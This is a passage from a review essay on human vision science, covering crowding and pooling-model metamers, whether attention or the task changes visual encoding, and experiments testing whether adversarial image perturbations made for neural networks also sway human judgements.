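Doerig and his co-authors tested a range of models on 40 such displays, though some models could handle only part of the set. AlexNet, an early deep network for classifying photographs, produced crowding but no uncrowding, as did a texture model with windows that grow with eccentricity. Only one model succeeded consistently. It first groups shapes by drawing imaginary contours between them, then lets only members of the same group interfere with one another, but it still failed with stars and some irregular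 shapes. The team also warns that, without an objective measure of grouping, researchers can choose the groups to suit the results.

Bouma's law can also overestimate how far interference reaches. In *Shrinking Bouma's window*, Bornet, Doerig and colleagues (2021) modelled an experiment in which people judged the tilt of one bar among 284 others, with the target 6° from the centre of gaze. The experimenters bred new displays from the ones that each person found easiest. Performance improved over six generations, mostly because of changes to the bars right next to the target. Changes to bars more than 1° away made hardly any difference, although Bouma's law predicts interference from everything within 3°. Again, only models with a grouping stage reproduced the human results.

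Grouping also seems to take time. In *Dynamics of vision*, when the display lasted 160 milliseconds, flankers that formed rectangles or cubes crowded a vernier less than separate lines did. When it lasted 20 milliseconds, all of these flankers caused strong crowding.

### The case for fixed windows

Rosenholtz and colleagues reply that critics base their intuitions on models that average only a few features. They argue that a realistic model would keep something like 1,000 statistics. With that many, how well pooling preserves a target depends on its neighbours, even though the pooling windows never change. For example, images synthesised from their model preserve a letter surrounded by black letters better when it is white than when it is black.

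They also suggest that grouping may help people find the target without making it any clearer. Crowding leaves people unsure where things are. If the squares form an obvious row, the vernier stands out from it, and the observer knows which lines to judge. They cite an experiment in which people identified a letter more easily when it was the only white one among black flankers, or the only black one among white flankers. Performance got worse when the experimenters added more letters of the target's colour further away, so that the target was no longer the only letter of its colour.

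Such cues could account for some uncrowding, but only if the model preserves the vernier's offset. Rosenholtz and colleagues acknowledge that for some vernier displays, the model represents the target less well as flankers are added. In a 2022 conference abstract, *High-Level Effects in Crowding Cannot Be Explained by High-Dimensional Pooling*, Manassi reports that the model explained none of the effects from six studies. One could test the cueing idea by making the vernier's position unmistakable in every display and checking whether the extra squares still helped.

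The dispute is over whether distant squares change what information survives, because the windows adapt to the picture, or only provide a cue that changes how well people can use that information. On both accounts, whether a person notices a small change in one place depends on the rest of the picture.

### One tolerance for every image

Setting a single tolerance for all images based on the most demanding photograph would be wasteful. The number of windows needed to cover an image grows with the inverse square of their diameter, so a scaling of 0.22 takes about 2.7 times as many windows as 0.36. In a picture of a lawn, most of that extra detail would make no difference to someone looking at the centre. Some photographs would need even smaller windows, because 0.22 is an average. For two of the scene-like photographs, Wallis and colleagues estimated a critical scaling of about 0.14, and they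 suspected that the true values were lower still.

A per-pixel limit, such as the 4/255 used for ImageNet, doesn't depend on the image's content. It allows the same change to gravel as to lettering, and doesn't distinguish a coarse pattern from a fine one. The crowding and texture experiments show that changes of equal size in pixel values can differ greatly in how visible they are. Those changes were much larger than the limit allows, however, so the experiments don't show that people can see perturbations within it.

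The obvious remedy is a measure of difference closer to human vision. Mahncke and colleagues compared 12 candidates and found that a set of texture statistics like those in pooling models predicted people's answers best. It still predicted them much less accurately than a model that was given the distortion settings and allowed for differences between individual photographs. They suggest that a better measure might have to weight each feature differently depending on how the whole image is organised.

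## Does attention change what people can tell apart?

Suppose someone tells the viewer of the dog photograph to attend to the collar while keeping their eyes on the nose. The light reaching the eye is the same, but the viewer now notices the colour fading. Attention may have changed what the visual system encodes, so that the collar registers in more detail. Or the encoding may be the same, and the viewer may make better use of it by relying on the part about the collar and disregarding the rest.

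These explanations have different consequences for models meant to match human vision. If attention changes the encoding, it could let a person tell apart two images that were previously metamers for them, so a list of metamers would have to state what the person was attending to. If attention only affects how people use a fixed encoding, the same images remain metamers wherever the person attends, and attention matters only for differences that the visual system has already registered.

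### Separating the limit from the gain

Freeman and Simoncelli's metamer experiments offer a way to test this, because the curve they fitted, d′ = α(1 − s_c²/s²), keeps the critical scaling, s_c, separate from the gain, α. They derived the curve by imagining an observer who averages image features over windows, just as the model does. Suppose the model's windows are twice as wide as the observer's, so that four of the observer's windows fit inside each of the model's. Two synthetic images must agree on the model's average, which is the average of those four. That leaves three independent ways for the observer's four averages to differ between the images, so three-quarters of the potential difference survives and d′ is 75% of its maximum. When the observer's windows are as large as the model's, no difference survives, and multiplying zero by a larger gain still gives zero. (Strictly, the formula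 describes the squared difference between the observer's responses to the two images, which Freeman and Simoncelli use as d′ when they calculate the percentage correct.)

If attention shrank the observer's windows, s_c would fall. If attention only helped people use what they had already encoded, α would rise and s_c would stay the same. But α would also rise if attention strengthened neural responses relative to their noise without changing the windows, so a rise in α wouldn't show that the encoding is fixed. A stable s_c would show only that attention doesn't recover the detail lost in averaging.

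### Four observers, two controls

Freeman and Simoncelli repeated their texture experiment twice with the same four observers. In one version, they showed each image for 400 milliseconds instead of 200. In the other, they divided the picture into six wedges and calculated which wedge differed most between the two images about to appear. A short line at the centre of gaze then pointed to that wedge.

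The gain generally rose with longer viewing and with the cue, although some observers were already performing close to their best. The critical scaling did not differ detectably from its original value (P = 0.18 for longer viewing and P = 0.30 for the cue).

A P value of 0.30 means that if the cue had no effect on critical scaling, chance would produce a difference at least this large 30% of the time. That is weak evidence of no effect, especially with four people. To reach significance (P = 0.05) with so few, the average shift must be at least about 1.6 times the standard deviation of the individual shifts. If that standard deviation were 0.05, an average drop from 0.48 to 0.41 would not be significant.

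But the experiment could detect a large shift. In both versions, critical scaling stayed above the 0.26 that Freeman and Simoncelli found with their energy model (P = 0.0064 for longer viewing and P = 0.018 for the cue). So attention did not come close to halving the windows, but it could still have shrunk them by 10% or 15%.

Collecting more trials near the threshold would improve the estimate of s_c only slowly. Even with a gain of 3, windows 10% larger than the critical size would give only about 53% correct in this task. Each observer completed 96 trials per scaling in the cueing experiment, so the standard error of a score near chance was about five percentage points. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve at larger scalings.

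The line that cued attention may sometimes have pointed away from the most obvious difference, because Freeman and Simoncelli chose the wedge by its squared pixel error, and equal pixel errors can differ greatly in visibility. They also tested only voluntary attention. Observers compared synthetic images only with each other, so the experiment did not test whether attention makes it easier to tell a synthetic image from the original photograph.

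Wallis and colleagues tested that comparison in *Image content is more important than Bouma's Law for scene metamers*, to check a suggestion by Cohen, Dennett and Kanwisher that focused attention can sometimes overcome the limits of a texture-like encoding. They used images from a second pooling model, whose statistics came from an artificial neural network. They found little evidence that telling people where to attend helped them distinguish the synthetic images from the originals. This doesn't support the idea that attention restores lost detail, but it is only weak evidence for a fixed limit, because the cue may not have shifted attention enough to test the idea. Wallis and colleagues also caution that the result may be specific to their procedure and model.

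### A fixed limit with a shrinking tolerance

Even if critical scaling never changes, attention can change how much distortion a person tolerates in practice. Take s_c = 0.48 and suppose that a difference counts as visible when d′ reaches 1, which corresponds to about 60% correct in Freeman and Simoncelli's task. Rearranging the formula gives the scaling at which that happens:

s = s_c / √(1 − 1/α)

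d′ reaches 1 at a scaling of about 0.83 with a gain of 1.5, and at about 0.59 with a gain of 3. These gains are illustrative, not measured. At 10° from the centre of gaze, the larger gain reduces the widest acceptable window from 8.3° to 5.9°, while the critical window stays at 4.8°. An image made with s = 0.7 would pass this test with the less attentive observer (d′ = 0.8) and fail with the more attentive one (d′ = 1.6).

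An engineer who needs images that nobody can distinguish under any instructions should therefore use the critical scaling. If some visible difference is acceptable, the engineer has to specify how attentive the observer is, because the acceptable scaling then depends on the gain.

It isn't clear what the gain represents in the brain. Kurzawski, Broderick and colleagues (2024), in *A Foveated Model Of Visual Discrimination Based On Windowed Texture Statistics*, tried to predict how well people distinguish images whose luminance or energy averages had been matched over windows larger than the critical size. They concluded that accurate predictions must account for information that later stages of vision lose. If so, the gain partly reflects that loss, and attention could change the encoding in those later stages without changing the earlier limit.

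### What cues do to peripheral vision

Plenty of evidence from outside metamer experiments shows that attention improves performance at the attended place, as Lee and Carrasco found, and the effect can be large. In *Color diversity judgments in peripheral vision*, Hawkins, Evans and colleagues (2022) showed people a ring of 24 coloured letters, about 21° from the centre of gaze, for 300 milliseconds. Just before the letters appeared, an arc marked the quarter of the ring to attend to. Participants reported one letter from that quarter and then judged whether the colours in part of the ring were varied or similar. In the second experiment, 21 people were right 79.0% of the time about the marked quarter and 67.3% about the rest, with an average d′ of 1.69 and 0.96. They were also less confident about the rest, so they had some sense of how little they had seen there.

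Attention may not account for the whole difference. The question about the unmarked part covered 18 letters instead of six and always came in the second half of the session. Hawkins and her co-authors also did not track eye movements. On some trials, they put a letter at the centre of the screen when the arc appeared, and participants identified it 96% of the time in the first experiment. This shows that people were looking at the centre at that moment, but they then had up to half a second to glance towards the marked quarter.

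Crowding experiments are a closer comparison with the pooling experiments. Gong, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociable Effects of Endogenous and Exogenous Attention on Crowding*, asked 37 students whether a letter T was upright or inverted. The T appeared for 60 milliseconds with an H above it and another below. Beforehand, either a dot flashed 8° from the centre of gaze, attracting involuntary attention, or an arrow at the centre pointed to one side. Each cue indicated the T's side three times out of four. A dot on the correct side improved accuracy whether the letters followed within 200 milliseconds or after a longer delay. An arrow pointing to the correct side helped only after the longer delay, as expected if voluntary attention takes time to deploy, and even then it helped less than the dot.

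Gong and colleagues interpret this as a reduction in crowding. But the T always had flankers, so the cues might have helped just as much with an isolated letter. Critical spacing, the distance at which flankers stop interfering, measures crowding more directly. Gong and colleagues describe an experiment by Bowen and co-workers in which people judged the tilt of a striped patch. Involuntary attention made responses faster and reduced the critical spacing, whereas voluntary attention only made responses faster.

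Critical spacing may shrink even if the windows stay the same size. If experimenters define it as the distance at which performance reaches a fixed level, anything that improves performance will reduce it, just as raising the gain from 1.5 to 3 in the worked example moved the point where d′ reached 1. To tell smaller windows from a general improvement in performance, one would have to measure where the flankers' effect begins. Freeman and Simoncelli wrote that some involuntary cues, as well as days of intensive practice, might reduce the critical spacing of crowding, and that if either also reduced critical scaling in a metamer experiment, they would conclude that receptive fields had shrunk.

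Yeshurun and Carrasco reported in 1998 that drawing involuntary attention to a target can make performance worse, which is harder to explain as better use of a fixed encoding. Their observers looked for a patch of lines tilted differently from the surrounding texture. Drawing attention to the patch helped when the patch was in the periphery but hurt when it was near the centre of gaze. Yeshurun and Carrasco proposed that attention increases spatial resolution, which is useful in the periphery but harmful at the centre, where resolution is already too fine for the scale of the texture. This is some of the best evidence that involuntary attention changes the encoding itself. The experiment didn't test metamers, though, so it doesn't establish that attention would lower critical scaling.

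### Signs of attention in the brain

Strappini, Galati and colleagues (2017), in *Perceptual integration and attention in human extrastriate cortex*, scanned the brains of 12 people while they attended to striped patches on one side of the screen and ignored similar patches on the other. Flankers crowd a target more strongly when their tilt is similar to the target's. On the attended side, people were right 46% of the time with similar flankers and 83% with dissimilar ones, where chance was 33%.

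Similar flankers also produced more activity in V1 than dissimilar ones, but only on the attended side. They did so in V2 and an area around V4 too, where the difference didn't detectably depend on attention. The effect of attention in V1 could reflect signals sent back from later areas, because the scanner measures blood oxygen over several seconds, long enough for those signals to arrive. More activity also doesn't necessarily mean more information about the target, since the patches that people found hardest to judge produced the most activity.

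Gong and colleagues recorded electrical activity at the scalp, which gives much more precise timing. Crowding usually weakens a brain response called the N1, which peaks about 200 milliseconds after the letters appear. A correct dot cue strengthened the N1 only after the short delay, and a correct arrow cue only after the long one. These effects were statistically marginal (P = 0.041 and P = 0.03), and the broader test for each type of cue did not reach significance.

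### Knowing which evidence to use

A cue can improve performance without affecting the encoding, by letting people ignore irrelevant evidence. Suppose a faint change appears in one of two displays, at any of four places. The evidence is noisy at all four places, and d′ is 1 where the change appears. An observer who knows where the change will be can compare the two displays at that place, and will be right 76% of the time. An observer who doesn't know has to monitor all four places. If this observer chooses the display with the single strongest piece of evidence, noise at one of the other places will sometimes exceed the signal, and accuracy will fall to about 65%.

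An experimenter who converted 65% to d′ in the usual way would get 0.54. The cue would then appear to nearly double d′, even though the encoding had not changed. In a metamer experiment, this benefit would raise the gain but not change critical scaling, because knowing where to look doesn't help when no location contains any evidence. Experimenters can reduce the problem by marking the relevant location after the display disappears. Every observer then knows which evidence to use, whether or not they had a cue beforehand.

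When people are free to move their eyes, a cue can also help by changing where they look. A conference abstract, *Cueing directs attention towards visual search items, rather than enhancing their processing*, separates failures to look at a target from failures to recognise it after looking at it. Marking every possible target reduced misses because people were more likely to look directly at the faint ones.

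### Failing to notice what is in plain view

In inattentional blindness, people who are busy with one thing fail to notice something unexpected in plain view. Nartker and colleagues found that people who said they hadn't noticed an unexpected red line still did better than chance at saying which side it had been on. As a group, these "non-noticers" had some information that their first answer didn't reveal, which counts against the obvious explanation that the visual system doesn't encode things people aren't attending to.

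Someone expecting the line would presumably almost never get its side wrong, so inattention still made people much less accurate. The experiment doesn't show whether their visual systems never encoded much about the line, or encoded it and lost the information before the question came. In a study of invariance, "I didn't see anything" is therefore poor evidence that a change didn't affect the visual system, though it may be good evidence that the change didn't affect what the person did.

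### The dispute over "Visual Attention in Crisis"

The disagreement about cues is part of a wider argument over how much attention explains. Rosenholtz banned the word "attention" in her laboratory for a year, then argued in *Visual Attention in Crisis* (2024) that peripheral vision better explains many effects that researchers had attributed to attention.

Her main target was feature integration theory, which Treisman and Gelade proposed in 1980. According to this theory, people register simple features such as colour and tilt across the whole visual field at once, but need attention to combine them. The evidence came largely from visual search experiments, in which people quickly find a tilted line among upright ones but are slow to find a white vertical line when each of the other lines has only one of those properties.

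Rosenholtz proposes that the second search is slow because people can't tell from peripheral vision whether the target is there. She found that images synthesised from the pooled texture statistics of a patch with no white vertical line could contain such a line. The same statistics preserved the presence or absence of a single tilted line. She reports that peripheral vision accounted for 75% of the variation in difficulty across one set of ten search conditions.

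She also points out that two standard tests of whether a task needs attention, dual-task experiments and visual search, often give conflicting results. In a dual-task experiment, people do one task at the centre of gaze and another in the periphery at the same time. If performance barely suffers, researchers conclude that the peripheral task needs little attention. By that test, recognising a type of scene needs little attention, yet people find it hard to search for one scene among many others. Rosenholtz attributes this difficulty to crowding, which makes scenes harder to recognise in the more cluttered search displays.

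Thirty commentaries accompanied the article. Hardly anyone defended feature integration theory, but most commentators denied that the field was in crisis or needed a new paradigm. Vanunu and Ratcliff accepted that peripheral vision accounts for part of change blindness and inattentional blindness. Carrasco replied that her laboratory had controlled for perceptual factors for decades, and pointed to the effects of attention on contrast sensitivity. Bornet, Herzog and Doerig objected that Rosenholtz relied on a pooling model that experiments had already refuted, including experiments in which adding squares made a vernier easier to judge.

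Rosenholtz replied to the evidence that attention influences crowding by arguing that a cue may improve performance without changing the peripheral representation. The example with four places shows how this could happen. But her argument shows only that many cueing results are compatible with a fixed representation, and it doesn't easily explain cues that make performance worse. Krauzlis, another commentator, reached a similar view from recordings of brain activity, but cautioned that the same recordings would fit pooling windows that change with attention.

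Rosenholtz accepts that peripheral vision alone can't explain inattentional blindness, or why people perform worse when doing two tasks at once, even when both are at the centre of gaze. She agrees that these require some further mechanism, but she and the psychologist Steven Most disagreed about what it selects. He cited a driving experiment in which people following blue arrows reacted better to a blue motorcycle than to a gold one, and took this to mean that they were attending to a colour. Rosenholtz replied that the drivers were probably prioritising whatever their task required, and that watching for anything blue takes less effort than watching for blue arrows. She suggests that people can only carry out tasks up to a certain complexity. If so, the effects of attention depend on the task a person is trying to do.

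## Does the task change which differences matter?

If someone sees two photographs of a gravel path, taken a metre apart, a rough summary of the texture is enough for them to tell that both paths are made of gravel. To tell whether the photographs are identical, they have to compare details, such as the positions of individual pebbles, that peripheral vision preserves poorly.

Ziemba and Simoncelli (2021), in *Opposing effects of selectivity and invariance in peripheral vision*, measured both abilities with artificial textures. They made each texture from white noise, as in the metamer experiments, but matched a photograph's texture-like statistics over the whole image instead of window by window. They call the images made from one set of statistics a "family", and each image a "sample". Two samples from a family look like two pieces of the same material, with the details in different places.

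In the main experiment, four observers looked at a fixed point while three circular patches appeared one after another in the same peripheral location, each for 100 milliseconds. The observers had to say whether the first or the last patch was the odd one out. In the family task, two patches were different samples from one family, and the odd patch came from another family. In the sample task, all three patches came from one family, but two were the same image and the odd one was a different sample.

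The patches ranged from 0.8° to 6.4° across, and their nearest edge was always 4° from the centre of gaze. As the patches grew, observers got better at the family task and worse at the sample task. The decline is surprising because a larger patch contains more differences between the samples. An observer could judge only the 0.8° nearest the centre of gaze, but people evidently can't do this.

Observers had to remember each patch for almost a second, so they might have stored only a summary of the larger ones. To test this, Ziemba and Simoncelli showed three patches at once for 300 milliseconds, at equal distances from the centre of gaze. The pattern of results was the same, and performance on the sample task with large patches was even closer to chance. In a third experiment, they also placed the patches 8° and 16° from the centre of gaze and enlarged the textures to match. The patch size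 at which people did equally well on both tasks grew roughly in proportion to distance from the centre of gaze, as the critical spacing for crowding does. That size would differ for other textures, because Ziemba and Simoncelli deliberately chose families that were hard to tell apart.

### How one set of averages produces both results

Suppose someone flips either a fair coin or one that lands heads 60% of the time, out of your sight, and tells you only the percentage of heads, rounded to the nearest five. With ten flips per run, two runs of the fair coin typically differ by almost 20 percentage points, so you can usually tell the runs apart but can't reliably tell which coin produced them. With 1,000 flips per run, two runs of the fair coin typically differ by about two points, which the rounding often hides, while the two coins differ by about ten. You can then identify the coin, but you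 often can't tell two of its runs apart.

In a small texture patch, the averages depend on which features happen to fall inside it, so two samples from the same family can have quite different averages. In a large patch, the averages settle towards the family's values, as the share of heads settles over many coin flips. So as patches get larger, someone who has only the averages will get better at recognising the family and worse at recognising the particular sample.

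But the brain presumably averages over windows of limited size, which don't grow when the patch does. A larger patch covers more windows, and the added windows could provide more evidence for both tasks. Ziemba and Simoncelli therefore built a model that computes 668 statistics in each window, with windows that grow with eccentricity. Because active neurons tend to dampen one another, the model divides each response by the overall strength of all the responses, then adds random noise. In both tasks, the simulated observer compares the first and last patches with the middle one and picks whichever differs more from it.

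The model's sample discrimination gets worse as patches grow, for two reasons. First, most of the windows that a small patch touches lie across its edge and contain only a little texture, so their averages vary a lot between samples. A larger patch fills a greater share of its windows completely, and the averages in full windows vary less. Second, the division weakens each window's response as the patch grows, which makes small differences harder to detect through the noise. Without the division, the simulated observer improved at both tasks as the patches grew.

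With windows the size of V1 receptive fields, the model didn't reproduce the human pattern at any noise level. It did with V2-sized windows (a scaling of 0.46) and a realistic amount of noise, and V4-sized windows improved the match. These windows are much wider than the scaling of 0.2 that Broderick and colleagues estimated for texture-like statistics, although here observers never compared a synthetic image with an original photograph. Ziemba and Simoncelli's result shows that a person's sensitivity can change in opposite directions on two tasks without any change in how the visual system encodes the image. It doesn't establish a precise window size, because they judged the fit by the overall pattern.

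### One face, three questions

In *Diagnostic Recognition*, Schyns (1996) found it surprising that research on recognising objects and research on categorising them had developed separately, since both concern how visual input matches what a person remembers. He and his colleagues later measured which parts of an image are "diagnostic", meaning that people rely on them to answer a particular question.

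In *Understanding Visual Categorization from the Use of Information*, Bonnar, Schyns and Gosselin (2001) taught 45 students to recognise ten faces, each with a neutral and a happy expression. A third of the students then named the person, another third said whether the face was male or female, and the rest said whether it was expressive or neutral.

The students saw only fragments of each face, through a technique called Bubbles. A computer separates the picture into layers, from coarse shading to fine detail, and covers each layer with a grey mask that has soft-edged holes in random places. It adjusts the number of holes to keep each person at about 75% correct. After hundreds of trials, the researchers calculate the percentage of correct answers when each spot was visible. A spot that makes no difference scores about 75%, and a diagnostic spot scores higher.

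To name the person, students relied on the eyes, mouth and chin. To judge the expression, they relied on the mouth and hardly at all on the eyes. When they judged sex, the most useful fine detail was around the eye on the left side of the picture. Students needed an average of 33 holes for identity, 20 for sex and 15 for expression. These counts don't show that identity needs twice as much of the face as expression, because a student who guessed would be right 10% of the time with ten names but 50% with two options.

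The diagnostic region also depends on which expressions are in the set. Here the only expression was a smile, so the mouth was an obvious place to look. *Diagnostic Features of Emotional Expressions Are Processed Preferentially* cites Hanawalt's 1944 suggestion that the mouth is most informative for happiness and the eyes for fear. A list of features that don't matter for "expression", based on smiles alone, would therefore be wrong for a set that included frightened faces.

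Bubbles measures which parts of a face help people answer correctly, not what they see. Students judging expression could presumably see the eyes well when a hole revealed them. The results also don't imply that an editor could change the eyes freely. Neutral eyes may add nothing to a visible smile, but tearful eyes might well change the answer.

### Invariant for which question?

Let E(x) be the visual system's encoding of an image x, and let D_q be the rule a person uses to turn that encoding into an answer to question q. The person's answer is D_q(E(x)). (The formula leaves out noise, which would make the answer a probability.) A change from x to y can leave the answer the same in two ways:

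- **E(x) = E(y).** The visual system has lost the difference, so the answer stays the same for every question. Two lights that produce the same cone responses are an example.
- **E(x) ≠ E(y), but D_q(E(x)) = D_q(E(y)).** The visual system has registered the difference, but it doesn't affect the answer to this question. The mirrored photograph of the dog is an example, as long as the question is which animal it shows.

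People can use the shape of someone's eyes to identify them, but have to ignore it when judging whether they are smiling. Similarly, in Ziemba and Simoncelli's experiment, the differences between samples are a nuisance in the family task but the only useful evidence in the sample task. Whether a difference matters therefore depends on the task. A model that discarded everything irrelevant to one task would match people on that task but fail on others that people find easy.

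All of this assumes that the task changes only D_q. If the task also changes E, it could alter which differences the visual system registers, or how clearly it registers them.

### Evidence that the task reshapes the encoding

Sereno and Lehky (2018), in *Attention Effects on Neural Population Representations for Shape and Location Are Stronger*, trained two monkeys to do two tasks with the same images. At the start of each trial, a cue indicated which task to do. A shape then appeared somewhere around the centre of gaze and, after a delay, three shapes appeared. In the shape task, the monkey had to look at the shape that matched the first, wherever it was. In the location task, it had to look at where the first shape had been, whatever shape was there now. In passive conditions, the monkey did not have to match anything.

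The researchers recorded neurons while the first shape was on the screen. They defined the distance between two stimuli as 1 − r, where r is the correlation between a group of neurons' responses to each. They then averaged this distance over all pairs of eight shapes or eight locations. In the anterior inferotemporal cortex (AIT), a late stage of object recognition, the average distance between shapes was 16.9% smaller when the monkeys attended to location than in the passive condition. Attending to shape hardly changed it (+1.1%). In the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), which helps guide eye movements, the task made little difference.

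Attending to shape increased the distances between locations in AIT by 22.9%, whereas attending to location increased them by only 6.3%, which was not significant. These results don't fit the obvious interpretation that the brain separates whatever the task requires it to separate.

The measurements are also indirect, because each neuron was tested with only three of the eight shapes during the matching tasks. Sereno and Lehky estimated its responses to the other five by multiplying its passive responses by a single factor for each task. They argue that this only adds noise, which would make real effects harder to find. But the method also relies on the assumption that attention scales all of a neuron's responses by the same proportion. Such scaling can't recover a difference that has already been lost, just as a higher gain can't in the metamer experiments.

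*Neural representations of visual categories are dynamically tailored to the discrimination required* (Poncet, Batziou and Chakravarthi, 2025) compared two very similar tasks in people. Participants saw photographs of birds, other animals and vehicles for 150 milliseconds each. In some blocks they said whether the photograph showed an animal, and in others whether it showed a bird. A bird and a dog have the same correct answer in the animal task but different ones in the bird task.

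The researchers recorded electrical activity at the scalp and analysed data from 17 people. No photograph appeared twice. For each moment after a photograph appeared, they trained a simple classifier to identify the photograph's category from the brain signals. When the question was about animals, the classifier could barely distinguish birds from other animals. When the question was about birds, it could do so from about 140 milliseconds, and the difference between the tasks was reliable from about 245 milliseconds. For other animals and vehicles, the classifier did equally well in both tasks.

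That last comparison matters because participants pressed different buttons for birds and dogs only when the question was about birds, so the classifier might have detected the upcoming response. If so, animals and vehicles should have been easier to distinguish when the question was about animals, because they needed different buttons only then. They weren't, which makes the button explanation less likely. It remains possible because the signals for animals and vehicles already differed so much that a small contribution from the response might not have shown up.

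Slower answers don't require a change in the encoding. People took about 100 milliseconds longer to respond to other animals when the question was about birds. We would expect this delay even with a fixed encoding if it places dogs closer to birds than to cars, because dogs would then be near the boundary between birds and everything else, where decisions are slower. A classifier's failure to separate birds from dogs in scalp recordings also doesn't mean that the participants couldn't have told them apart.

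Results from other studies are mixed. Poncet and colleagues describe a brain-scanning experiment by Bugatus and co-workers in which the task strongly affected responses in the prefrontal cortex. The task changed responses to object categories in high-level visual cortex only when two objects overlapped and people had to attend to one of them.

The evidence that people select different information for different tasks is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the task reshapes the encoding. Bonnar and colleagues observed this selection directly in people's answers, and Ziemba and Simoncelli's model shows how much a fixed encoding can explain. The task probably does reshape the encoding in later visual areas, perhaps through feedback that follows an initial stage that is much the same for every task. But neither the monkey nor the scalp recording studies tested whether changing the task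 lets someone distinguish two images that were previously metamers.

### Is all perception a task?

Rosenholtz takes the idea of selection furthest. *Demystifying visual awareness* proposes that all perception results from performing some task, whether or not the person is aware of the task, and that every visual task faces the same limit on complexity. She argues that, to a first approximation, the encoding and the available information stay the same across tasks, while the task changes which question the brain uses that information to answer, and so what the person comes to know.

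She describes a task as drawing a boundary in a space where each point is a possible image and each dimension is a feature that the visual system encodes. To decide whether the dog's collar is red or blue, the brain needs a boundary between the points for red collars and the points for blue ones. If the person must also say which way the dog is facing, the brain needs a more complicated boundary to separate the four combinations. When that boundary would exceed the limit, the brain uses a simpler one and makes mistakes.

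Rosenholtz's limit applies to the complexity of the boundary between categories, not to the difficulty of telling them apart. Coffee tables and dining tables overlap in size, so people will make mistakes even if the best boundary between them is a straight line. Other categories don't overlap, but only a complex boundary can separate them.

The proposal offers an explanation for why people miss things in plain view. One example is a film by Levin and Simons in which a woman's scarf disappears between two shots of a conversation. On this account, viewers who are following the conversation use a boundary that separates the scene from very different ones, and the versions with and without the scarf fall on the same side. Viewers who know they are looking for continuity errors can set up a more suitable task, and they noticed the scarf's disappearance more than any other change.

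Rosenholtz earlier favoured the view that attention narrows the pooling windows, which would change the encoding itself. She abandoned it partly because the same windows predicted both how well people identify crowded letters and which scenes they can't tell apart. She also thought the theory would still need a separate mechanism to carry out the task.

The main objection is that nobody has defined complexity well enough to test the theory. It might be the number of neurons that contribute to a decision, the number of flat surfaces needed to build the boundary, or how sharply the boundary curves. Each of these depends on the encoding, since two categories that are hard to separate in one set of features may be easy to separate in another. Until researchers choose a measure, they can call any task that people fail too complex. The idea of unconscious tasks creates a similar problem, because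 whatever a person notices or misses, one can propose a task that would explain it. Rosenholtz has suggested taking the features from a trained neural network and checking whether pairs of tasks that people struggle to combine need more complex boundaries than pairs they combine easily.

She also acknowledges that some evidence fits her account poorly. Many studies have found that attending to an object slightly increases its apparent contrast or size, with similar changes in neural responses. A limit on decision complexity doesn't readily explain why an object should look different, but a change in encoding could.

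## When do adversarial images change people's judgements?

As late as 2018, the usual view was that adversarial perturbations had no effect on people. Later experiments found that they can change people's judgements, but the effect ranges from two extra answers in a hundred to most answers. The size of the effect depends on how long people look, what question they answer, how large the perturbation is and which network the attacker used to design it.

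### Cats and dogs in 63 milliseconds

An attacker can calculate which changes would most mislead a network, but nobody can do this for a brain. But a perturbation that fools several networks often fools one the attacker has never examined, an effect called transfer. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested whether perturbations would transfer to people too. They designed each perturbation against ten networks at once. They put a layer in front of each network that blurred the parts of the image away from its centre, roughly as the eye does.

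Thirty-eight people looked at a cross and then saw a photograph, 14° across, for 63 or 71 milliseconds. Ten high-contrast noise patterns followed for 20 milliseconds each, to limit further processing of the photograph. People then pressed a button to say whether they had seen a cat or a dog. Other sessions used spiders and snakes, or broccoli and cabbage. The adversarial perturbation pushed the networks towards the wrong option and changed colour values by up to 32 out of 255. This is eight times the usual limit for ImageNet, and people could see the changes on the screen.

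People made more mistakes with the perturbed photographs than with unaltered ones, but any visual noise might do that. Elsayed and his co-authors therefore also tested the same perturbations flipped upside down. Flipping keeps a perturbation's strength and texture but breaks its alignment with the photograph, and the flipped versions changed the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of images. People still made more mistakes with the upright perturbations than with the flipped ones. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports the same experiment again and puts the difference at 4 to 9 percentage points.

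On some trials, neither answer was correct. For example, people might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" by up to 40 steps and have to choose between cat and dog. For all three pairs of categories, they chose the target category more than half the time. A perturbation that only hid parts of the aeroplane wouldn't favour dogs over cats, so this is better evidence that the perturbation contained something dog-like that people could use. In a longer preprint of the paper, the team reports that this bias was significant in quicker answers but not in slower ones.

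One NIPS reviewer of Elsayed and colleagues' 2018 paper objected that cats and dogs look alike when people see them so briefly. But they look just as alike when the perturbation is upside down, so the resemblance can't explain why upright perturbations caused more mistakes. The same reviewer pointed out that people normally look at things without a time limit, which is harder to answer. Elsayed and colleagues wrote that their perturbations generally don't change the answer of someone with unlimited time, and invited readers to check by looking at the pictures. The only measurement they report with longer viewing is a survey of 13 people about one picture, a spider that most people had called a snake after seeing it briefly.

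Veerabadran and colleagues later ran the cat and dog task online with no time limit. People chose the wrong animal for 13.5% of the photographs with upright perturbations and 8.9% of those with flipped ones. This difference of 4.6 percentage points is within the range found with brief viewing, so unlimited viewing did not remove the effect. The team suggests that part of the difference may arise simply because the upright perturbation obscures the parts of the animal that distinguish a cat from a dog.

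### Guessing what a machine would say

Some adversarial images don't contain a real object. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, used 48 patterns that an algorithm evolved until AlexNet labelled each one with high confidence, such as "bagel" for a round golden blob. They told people that a machine had labelled the patterns and asked them to guess the machine's labels, with no time limit. When people chose between the machine's label and a random one from the set, they picked the machine's 74% of the time.

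Other experiments in the series started from recognisable objects. When a patch of noise in one corner of a photograph had made a network misclassify it, people again preferred the network's label to a random one about 73% of the time. With handwritten digits, people could plainly see the original digit, so Zhou and Firestone asked them which *other* digit the network had classified it as. They chose the network's answer 16% of the time, where chance was 11%.

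Zhou and Firestone mostly report how many people did better than chance, usually more than 80%. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers argue in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) that this makes the agreement look stronger than it was. In one version, people saw all 48 labels at once, and 88% of them beat chance. But that count included everyone who matched the machine on at least two of the 48 images, and half of those who matched it on one. By that measure, 45% of people guessing at random would beat chance. On average, people matched the machine on 10% of the images, where chance was 2%, and nobody matched it on as many as half. The average was almost the same when Zhou and Firestone didn't mention the machine and just asked "What is this?"

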